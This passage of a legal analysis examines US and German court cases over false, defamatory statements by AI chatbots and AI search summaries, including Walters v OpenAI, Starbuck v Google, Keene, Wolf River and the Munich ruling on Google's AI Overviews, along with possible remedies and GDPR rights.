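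A provider would have a better argument if its chatbot found a blog post about Ms A and quoted it word for word, since the blogger would be the author. Summaries fall in between. When a summary merges accurate pages about two dentists into one false biography, other people supplied the facts, but the harm comes from the connection the system made.

Google did not invoke Section 230 in its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit, though it may do so later. Neither the Starbuck ruling nor the earlier ruling in favour of OpenAI decides whether Section 230 applies to AI output. Google also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

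### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is a radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link. After more questions it produced a summary containing an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money.

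Riehl was in a good position to notice that the accusation was false, because he sat on the foundation's board and knew that ChatGPT made things up. Goldman adds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

In May 2025 a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in *Walters v OpenAI* for three reasons. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes these reasons as independent of each other, so Walters would have had to overcome all three.

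The court's first reason was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Riehl had seen repeated warnings and had previously received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT. The court found that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as stating actual facts without checking it, and Riehl himself had not believed it.

This is the most contestable part of the ruling. Volokh had argued before the case ended that a communication can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. That seems right as a general rule, since someone who hears that a dentist "may have" lost her licence might well book with another dentist. The law also varies between states. Adams points out that in Delaware a plaintiff does not have to show that the recipient believed the statement.

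The second reason was lack of fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would produce false statements. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took, which would be strict liability rather than negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. The court also classed him as a public figure, partly because of his audience of 1.2 million per quarter-hour, and found no actual malice. Walters did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading".

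Goldman sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards. A company that large more or less sets those standards, so it will probably always meet them, while a smaller competitor may not.

Finally, Walters could not recover any damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had not first asked OpenAI for a retraction. Presumed damages were also unavailable because he admitted that he had not been harmed and because, on a matter of public concern, they would have required actual malice.

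Goldman thinks the suit should never have been brought and says it therefore offers only limited lessons. The lesson providers would most like to draw is about disclaimers. Goldman notes that if a general disclaimer is enough to defeat liability, this type of litigation is over. But the Georgia court relied both on the disclaimer and on the fact that the reader knew better than to believe the output.

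If Ms A sued in the United States, she would start from a much stronger position than Walters did. Her patients believed the chatbot and cancelled their appointments, so she could show both that readers took its statements as fact and that she suffered a loss. As a private person, she would need to prove only negligence. She could supply the evidence Walters lacked by calling an expert to testify that a reasonable provider would respond to a letter like hers with the steps OpenAI has described to regulators, such as a forced web search.

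### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. His suit differs from Walters's mainly in that he complained to the company more than once before suing. The following account comes from his legal complaint, which the court had to accept as true at this stage.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist and would produce arguments for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, shortly after Google merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini, he posted again. The employee then wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

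Starbuck sent written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal department received them. He is suing over 22 later outputs, dated from 14 August to 17 October. They included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the sources Google's systems cited for such claims were also invented. Google does not contend that any of the 22 outputs is true.

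According to Particle News' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*, Google said outside court that most of the examples came from Bard errors it had dealt with in 2023, and that it could not reproduce many of the prompts in its consumer products. It also pointed out that Gemma, the model it later withdrew from its AI Studio website, is an open model separate from the Gemini app. The Bard explanation does not apply to the claims now before the court, since the 22 outputs date from 2025.

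Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone else received the outputs, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered damage. Judge Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026. At this stage, Delaware requires only that it be "reasonably conceivable" that the plaintiff could win, which the judge equated with possibility rather than probability.

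To show publication, Starbuck relied on two people who had approached him in 2025 about things they had read in Google's AI products. He also alleged that the chatbot had "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output while accusing the AI of routinely producing falsehoods. The judge replied that accepting this argument would mean assuming that the AI never produced anything true, and that at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour.

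Google's warnings did not help it either, because Starbuck had not mentioned them and the judge did not know what they said or which users had seen them. She said the Georgia ruling was different because that court had decided only after discovery, when each side must hand over documents and witnesses answer questions, and she had no comparable evidence.

Google argued that Tennessee's stricter rule on damages applied because Starbuck lives there. The judge found that the choice of rule made no difference, since Starbuck's fear of an attack on himself or his family could count as emotional distress.

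### The chatbot's "admission" as evidence of malice

Starbuck's most unusual argument concerns actual malice. He says that Google's AI generated an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disagree with. Google suggested that he obtained this output through manipulative prompts.

Judge Adams thought it possible that the AI can examine its own programming, knows that its makers designed it to defame the plaintiff, and reported this accurately. She called this theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before discovery. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) identifies this theory as the notable feature of the case.

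Given how language models work, the theory is very weak. A model's account of its own design is generated text, like ChatGPT's explanation of how it had concluded that Lukasz Olejnik was male. The model has no information about its makers' motives beyond what its training text contains, and a user who asks whether Google built it to harm conservatives has already supplied most of the answer. Unless Google had connected the chatbot to its usage logs, the figure of 2,843,917 users was also generated text, not a count. Its precision is no more evidence of accuracy than that of the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

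Google could test both outputs by repeating the questions and also asking them about invented activists. If the number of users changed between answers, or the model produced a statement that it was biased against the invented activists, the admission would be weak evidence.

The judge found only that the theory was possible, not that it was persuasive. She left the circumstances of the output for discovery, where Starbuck can look for much better evidence, such as engineers' messages, records of system changes, and logs of what other users saw.

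Starbuck's notices to Google's legal department are a stronger basis for actual malice. The judge said Starbuck might be able to prove that the notices identified the same false statements, that they reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people could have acted but did not. Google argued that the notices had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. The judge was not convinced that the people responsible were outside the legal department, and Google had no binding precedent requiring Starbuck to write to anyone else.

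Much will depend on what the notices contained, which the judge did not know because neither side had filed them. The claim about the Capitol riot appears four times among the 22 outputs, on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August. If Starbuck had already reported it, the later repetitions seem to count against Google. The story about the shooting appears once, in October. Google could not have learned from a letter about the riot that its model would invent a shooting. Starbuck would have to argue that a company is reckless if it knows its model keeps inventing crimes for one particular man and lets it continue answering questions about him.

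No later ruling in the case had come to light by early December 2026.

### The same question about search summaries

In September 2026 a federal court in Illinois considered Google's warnings in a different setting. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and earned a pardon by gathering evidence for the FBI against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. Apple TV made a series from his memoir. In 2025, when people searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth", Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women. The system may have confused him with Hall.

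Judge Thomas Durkin let most of the claim proceed. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Google argued that AI Overviews carry a notice that they "may include mistakes" and are only a starting point for research. Keene replied that his lawyer's test searches showed no such notice, and the judge treated this as a factual dispute to resolve later.

Google also relied on *Walters*, and the judge went further in distinguishing that case. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had received many signs that it was unreliable. But someone who types a name into Google wants facts, and Google describes its search engine as a way to find "relevant and reliable information". Each summary cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false claim, so Google said readers could check. The judge thought the citation made the claim more credible, and that many readers would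 have no reason to click on it.

That is surely closer to how people behave, and it resembles the Canadian regulators' focus on how people were allowed to use ChatGPT. A Munich court has considered a similar defence of AI Overviews under German law.

It is now fairly clear that *Walters* is a weak precedent for providers. Two courts have declined to apply it to cases at an early stage, one of them partly because ordinary searchers are not like Riehl. However, neither court has ruled that a warning is worthless, and Google can make the argument again if it proves that a prominent notice appeared beside every summary.

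### Wolf River, Battle and Meta

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has the clearest evidence of financial loss. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. According to the company, none of the pages that Google's AI Overview cited mentioned one.

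Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. One customer had ended a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive told them that the claims were false. In a letter served with the suit, the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and it later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. Reason's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the plaintiff appears not to be a public figure and can point to specific lost business. We found no later decision. The GDPR would not protect Wolf River because it is a company.

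Jeffery Battle's case concerns an AI-generated summary in which Microsoft's Bing search engine combined him with a man who has a similar name. Battle is an Air Force veteran, while Jeffrey Leon Battle was one of a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban. According to BCLP's *AI and Your Business*, the summary ended with a notice that AI had written it from several online sources and a suggestion that readers follow the links.

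Battle sued without a lawyer. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* notes that he asked for money and the lasting removal of the false information, which makes his suit the closest to a request under Article 16 or 17. On 23 October 2024, a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration and stayed the case. Arbitration is usually private, so the public may never learn whether Microsoft had to change anything.

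Starbuck's other suit, against Meta, ended in a settlement. According to Fortune, he discovered in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot linked him to the Capitol riot, after a motorcycle dealership attacked him by posting a screenshot of the answer. Meta made some kind of fix, but The Daily Signal reported that in April 2025 Starbuck found Meta's AI voice feature still producing the claim, with an invented guilty plea, and suggesting that the authorities consider taking away his parental rights.

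If that is accurate, Meta had corrected one product and missed another. Starbuck sued that month for $5 million. Particle News reports that the two sides settled in August 2025 and that he later advised Meta on AI issues. The settlement contains no judicial finding on whether Meta was at fault.

### How a complaint can create a duty to correct

Before anyone complains, a provider can say it did not know that its model was producing a particular falsehood. In *Walters*, the court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known. That defence is much weaker after a detailed complaint. Volokh wrote in Reason (2025) that if Google's executives and lawyers knew of the false statements and the company kept publishing them, this might be enough for actual malice. He stressed that the company's knowledge matters, not the AI's.

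The law firm Benesch tells plaintiffs' lawyers that a case based on a single hallucination is hard, and that repeated outputs, prior notice and a failure to correct make a case stronger. Walters also could not get punitive damages because he had not requested a retraction. An American in Ms A's position should therefore write to the company before suing, and include the exact sentence, a link to the patient's conversation and their own entry in the dental register.

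Keene's case may become the best test of this. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that, by his account, Google apologised and blamed an AI error. One of the summaries he complained about described him as serving life in prison in Butner, North Carolina. In his amended complaint of October 2026, he alleges that an AI Overview repeated the claim on 15 June 2026, almost a year later. If he can prove that he complained and that the claim was repeated, Google will find it hard to say that it did not know.

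Some of his newer examples are less convincing. For instance, he objects to a September 2026 summary that called him a former "drug-dealing kingpin". He denies ever having been a kingpin, but given his guilty plea, the dispute is about exaggeration. Google also had little warning of this claim, because his 2025 complaints were about murders and life sentences.

A provider could also argue that it knew of the falsehood but could not stop it. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have solved the problem, but Judge Adams knew of no binding precedent that required this at such an early stage. The argument will matter more at trial. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can block a single detail about a public figure, which suggests that a large provider would struggle to show that it could not stop a falsehood.

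The resulting duty is much narrower than the one in the GDPR. It covers only statements that damage a reputation, so Max Schrems could not use it to correct his date of birth. It also requires only that the company stop publishing the false statement. A company that blocks every answer about Ms A therefore faces little further risk under defamation law.

Fear of liability could lead providers to hide even accurate reports. Truth would be a complete defence in court, but blocking a name is cheaper than defending a suit.

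### What a winning plaintiff would get

Courts usually remedy defamation by awarding money for lost business, damage to reputation and distress, and can add punitive damages in serious cases. Keene seeks both compensatory and punitive damages, but his complaint leaves the amount unclear. Bot Mutiny found a minimum of $2.5 million on the complaint's first page and what appears to be $250 million further on.

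For most private people the sums would be far smaller. If Ms A lost six patients who each brought in $500 a year, she would lose $3,000 a year, less than a lawyer would charge for a few days' work. OpenAI's defence team in *Walters* had at least six lawyers from three firms. A complaint to a European regulator is free, but it can take a long time, as the complaints in Dublin show.

No US court is known to have ordered a provider to change a model because of a false statement about a person. The nearest example on Volokh's list is an order that made OpenAI cut off a mentally ill and dangerous user from ChatGPT for three weeks, but it left the model unchanged. Settlements might achieve more, since a company can promise technical changes that a court would hesitate to order, but their terms are usually confidential.

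A court could in principle go further after a trial. American judges have traditionally avoided injunctions against speech because of the First Amendment, but many will now forbid a defendant to repeat a specific statement that a court has found false and defamatory. Such an order might forbid Google to publish the claim that Keene is serving a life sentence. Google could comply by filtering the model's outputs, without changing its weights. An order to block Keene's name would be harder to defend, because it would also suppress true statements about him, including the story that made him famous.

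## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Two Munich publishers complained that Google's AI Overviews associated them with subscription scams. In May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (*Landgericht*, or LG) treated the summaries as Google's own statements and barred Google from repeating most of the accusations (LG München I, 2026). The court issued the order without a full trial and did not have to find Google at fault.

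### How the overviews went wrong

The larger publisher owns 12 imprints and sells their books and magazines through the online shop Verlagshaus24. The smaller one is its subsidiary. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam).

On 20 January 2026 this search produced an AI Overview that began, in translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It described subscription traps, ignored letters and frequent name changes, and linked the shop to two other firms, one of which had a similar name. Six days later the same search produced a different text, about "Premium Gold" packages that the shop supposedly billed after phone calls many customers could not remember.

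The publishers had no connection with either firm. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about another business, but that warning did not mention the publishers. The system had apparently merged several businesses into one, as a chatbot might confuse Ms A with another dentist.

The publishers' lawyer emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overview changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

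### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German law lets people and companies demand an end to false statements that damage their reputation, even if whoever made them was not at fault. Someone who only helps to spread another person's statement has lighter duties. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had applied these lighter duties to search engines, which must act only once they learn of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same duties applied to AI Overviews because they merely display other people's information.

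The Munich judges disagreed, partly because of how the overviews were written. A results page shows links and short extracts, but the overviews answered the question with "Yes", summed up the accusations, sorted them under headings such as "Typical scams" and described what customers could do. No linked page had this structure. Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result.

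The judges gave the most weight to the fact that the overviews contained claims found in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the two firms or described them as constantly changing their names.

The judges also saw a gap in protection if Google had to act only on obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the writers of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation, so nobody would be liable for an invented claim that takes some investigation to disprove.

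The invented link is the strongest of the three reasons. If independent wording were enough, almost any summary would be Google's own statement, even one that faithfully summarized someone else's false article. The gap in protection exists only when the sources don't contain the claim, since otherwise the victim can pursue the publisher of a page that does.

### Search results, autocomplete and the advice to check the links

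Google relied on two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court held that search engines need not check pages in advance, reasoning that nobody could find anything on the internet without them and that they have no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich judges replied that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, since ordinary links already make the mass of data manageable. Google also doesn't need to contact authors to compare an overview with the pages it draws on.

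In its 2013 autocomplete ruling, the Federal Court held Google responsible in principle for the search terms it suggests, but only once the company knew of a violation. The Munich judges distinguished that ruling because autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an AI Overview gives an answer.

The court did not decide whether Google is liable from the moment a false overview appears. It thought Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained twice. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

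Google also argued that sensible users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court answered with a rule from German press law about people who read only the front page. If a headline makes a complete statement, the newspaper is liable for it even when the article inside corrects it. The judges found that the overviews were also complete statements and contained no warning that they might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

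This is more convincing than the treatment of warnings in *Walters*, where the reader already knew not to believe the output. However, Google told the Illinois court in Keene's case that its overviews carry a notice about mistakes. If Google can prove that German users see such a notice, that would weaken one of the Munich court's arguments. The rule about front-page readers would still apply, because the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse it.

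### What Google had to prove

The court sorted the accusations into factual claims and opinions. It classed the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable. Google still lost on this point because the opinion rested mainly on the invented link to the two firms. A sworn statement supported the publishers' account that no link existed, and Google had no real evidence against it. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction.

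Google bore the burden of proof for factual claims that damage a reputation. It cited reviews in which customers complained of unfulfilled subscriptions and unfriendly service. The court held that posts by unknown users did not prove that the publishers ignored letters or withheld paid content, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked these claims at all.

This is probably the strictest part of the judgment. Some customers may well have had these experiences, but Google lost because its system presented their complaints as facts about the company. A sentence such as "some reviewers complain that nobody answers" would presumably have been easier to defend.

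The publishers lost on two claims. One was that they worked with a particular debt collection agency. The court did not consider this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The other was that they sold subscriptions in a dubious manner and collected debts. The judges wrote that neither overview contained this claim and that readers could at most infer it. This is odd, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning of a known scam involving exactly these practices. Google had to pay 80 per cent of the court costs.

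### How to obey a ban on something a model can reword

The order is an interim injunction. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or its managers face up to six months' detention. The court did not limit the ban to Germany.

Google argued that the risk of repetition had passed because machine learning had since revised the text. Under German law, a company normally removes that risk only by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeats the statement, and Google had not signed one. The judges added that, even on Google's account, the algorithms might produce the accusations again. This concern was reasonable, since two searches six days apart had produced different sets of accusations.

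German courts generally read such bans as covering any statement with the same core meaning. Google would still breach the ban if the model wrote "rip-off" instead of "scam", so a filter for the exact sentences from January would not be enough.

The simplest solution would be to show no AI Overview when someone searches for the publishers together with words like "scam". Users would still get the ordinary links. A chatbot provider has no such fallback, because it has nothing to show without the generated answer.

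Google could also have a second model compare each draft with its sources and delete any claims the sources do not support, which is close to what the judges had in mind. This would catch the invented link to the two firms but miss claims that come from customer reviews, because those have a source. Blocking every overview that names both the publishers and one of the firms would be cruder, and would have removed the later warning not to confuse the publishers with the firms. Unlearning or model editing would probably achieve little, since the error seems to have arisen when the system combined several web pages.

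Even a good filter will miss some banned claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users search for the publishers 20,000 times a year, that 5 per cent of the drafts contain a banned claim, and that the filter catches 99 per cent of those. Ten overviews with a banned claim would still appear, and the fines for them could in theory reach €2.5 million. In practice, German courts impose such fines only if the company was at fault, so Google could defend itself by showing what it had done to prevent the repetition. It would help to have records of regular tests, particularly tests run after each change of model.

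The order also refers only to AI Overviews in Google's search engine, so it is unclear whether it covers the same accusation in the Gemini app.

### A clinic that fixed its chatbot and still lost

A case decided two weeks earlier shows that a technical fix may help little in court. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic clinic in western Germany over its website's chatbot. The chatbot had answered yes and offered an appointment when asked whether the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. The clinic said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own texts, and both sides agreed that these contained no such claim.

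The clinic switched the chatbot off as soon as it received the association's warning. It then instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist), and added a filter that removed the word from answers. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that the chatbot could no longer make the false claims. But the clinic had refused to sign an undertaking, and on 12 May 2026 the court banned the claims under unfair competition law.

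The clinic had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and nobody could trace how it reached an answer. The judges replied that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot, because it had corrected it without difficulty. This reasoning could discourage companies from fixing errors quickly, although a company that left a known falsehood in place would hardly do better in court.

The filter may also have hidden true information, because it prevented the chatbot from telling patients that any doctor was a "Facharzt" (specialist). The clinic's website had advertised some of its employed doctors as specialists, though a few of them had since left.

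### The Frankfurt and Hamburg cases

German courts had already considered false AI statements in September 2025. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that a group of doctors in Frankfurt objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. They relied on competition law, which forbids dominant companies from unfairly obstructing other businesses. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* says the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted that an objectively wrong overview could amount to such obstruction, especially on medical questions. But the doctors lost because the overview was not false, so the court's remarks on liability did not affect the outcome.

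The Hamburg case concerned Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users publicly on the social network X, and on 6 August 2025 it posted a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the remark that a high share of its funds came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding, directly or indirectly.

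In LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court banned the claim, again under threat of fines of up to €250,000. It held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. It also reasoned that users would not discount the statements just because an AI had written them, since Grok described its answers as based on facts. The reasoning is barely a page long, and xAI had submitted nothing on whether the claim was true, so the order is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

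According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must now ensure that Grok no longer makes the claim. The order refers to one specific post. Deleting a post is easy, but Grok could write a similar one for another user.

### The contrary ruling in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a very different view of AI Overviews. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company sued under trade mark and unfair competition law, complaining that Google's AI answers listed cheap imitations of the company's brands when users asked for them. The company lost on both claims.

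The Berlin judges regarded the overviews as just a new format for search results. In their view, a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI is summarising other people's pages, and Google does not need to distance itself from the content. They also held that Google has no decisive influence on an overview's content, because the content depends on what others have published.

The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents the two rulings as contradictory. They do conflict on Google's influence over the text, and the Munich court seems to have the better argument. Google told that court that a revision by machine learning had removed the accusations, which is hard to reconcile with Google having no influence on them. The clinic in Hamm was also able to control its chatbot.

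The outcomes are easier to reconcile. A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the Berlin judges found no sign that users would connect Google with the perfumes. Moreover, the perfume company's complaint was about comparisons that the makers of the imitations had published and Google had repeated, so the court did not have to decide who is responsible for an accusation that appears in no source.

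In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees the courts in Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm converging on the same answer. This is broadly right for false statements, but Vetrugno does not discuss the Berlin ruling, and only the Munich and Hamburg cases concerned damage to someone's reputation.

### Where the appeals stand

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* quoted a company statement that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not about how AI Overviews work in general. No decision on an appeal had come to light by early December 2026. The publishers can enforce the injunction in the meantime.

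An appeal would go to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and German law allows no further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in interim proceedings. The Federal Court could consider AI Overviews only if one side brought a full action. It may hear the Hamm case sooner, because the judges there expressly allowed an appeal. That ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). But the Hamm case concerns a chatbot that a clinic put on its own website to win customers, not a search engine, so a ruling on it might leave Google's main argument open.

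### If the overview had been about a person

The Munich court did not apply the GDPR, because the GDPR protects only living people and the plaintiffs were companies. If patients read in an AI Overview that Ms A had lost her licence, she would have rights under the GDPR as well. But the judges noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, so a court might tell Ms A to rely on it instead of the German rules that the publishers used.

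The Court of Justice of the EU addressed part of this problem in September 2025 in *Quirin Privatbank*. A man had applied for a job at a German bank through an online careers network. A bank employee sent a message about his salary expectations to the wrong person, who knew the applicant and forwarded it to him. The applicant asked a German court to forbid the bank to disclose his data again.

The Court held that the GDPR itself gives no right to such a preventive injunction to someone who is not asking for erasure. But the GDPR does not stop countries from providing one in their own law, so Ms A could probably still use the German rules. A ban on future statements would help her more than erasure of a single overview, because Google generates a new one for each search.

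The Court also held in *Quirin Privatbank* that fear or annoyance can justify compensation if the person proves that they felt it and that the infringement caused it. An injunction does not reduce the compensation. Ms A could therefore seek both an injunction and compensation for the distress of not knowing how many patients had read the claim.

The Munich judges did not let Google use the exemption for hosts of other people's content, because they regarded the overviews as Google's own content. The marketplace in *Russmedia* could not use the same exemption, even though the advertisement was another person's content. The Court of Justice reasoned that the directive containing the exemption leaves data protection to other EU laws, so a controller cannot use the exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. The directive's hosting rules have since moved into the Digital Services Act, which also leaves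 data protection law unaffected.

The dispute between Munich and Berlin over who makes the statements in an overview would matter less for a person. Search engines have counted as controllers since 2014, so Google would owe Ms A duties under the GDPR on either view. The dispute could still affect what she has to prove. If a court treated the overview as a search result, it might apply *TU and RE v Google*, which would require her to show that the claim is manifestly inaccurate. She could easily do that with her register entry. If the overview instead claimed that she ignored patients' letters, she would struggle to disprove it, and the Munich approach, which put the burden on Google, would help her far more.

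The German court also acted quickly, granting the injunction less than four months after the publishers' first letter, while Max Schrems's complaint about his birthday has been pending since April 2024. But Google only has to stop making the statement, as under American defamation law, and it can comply by showing no overview at all.
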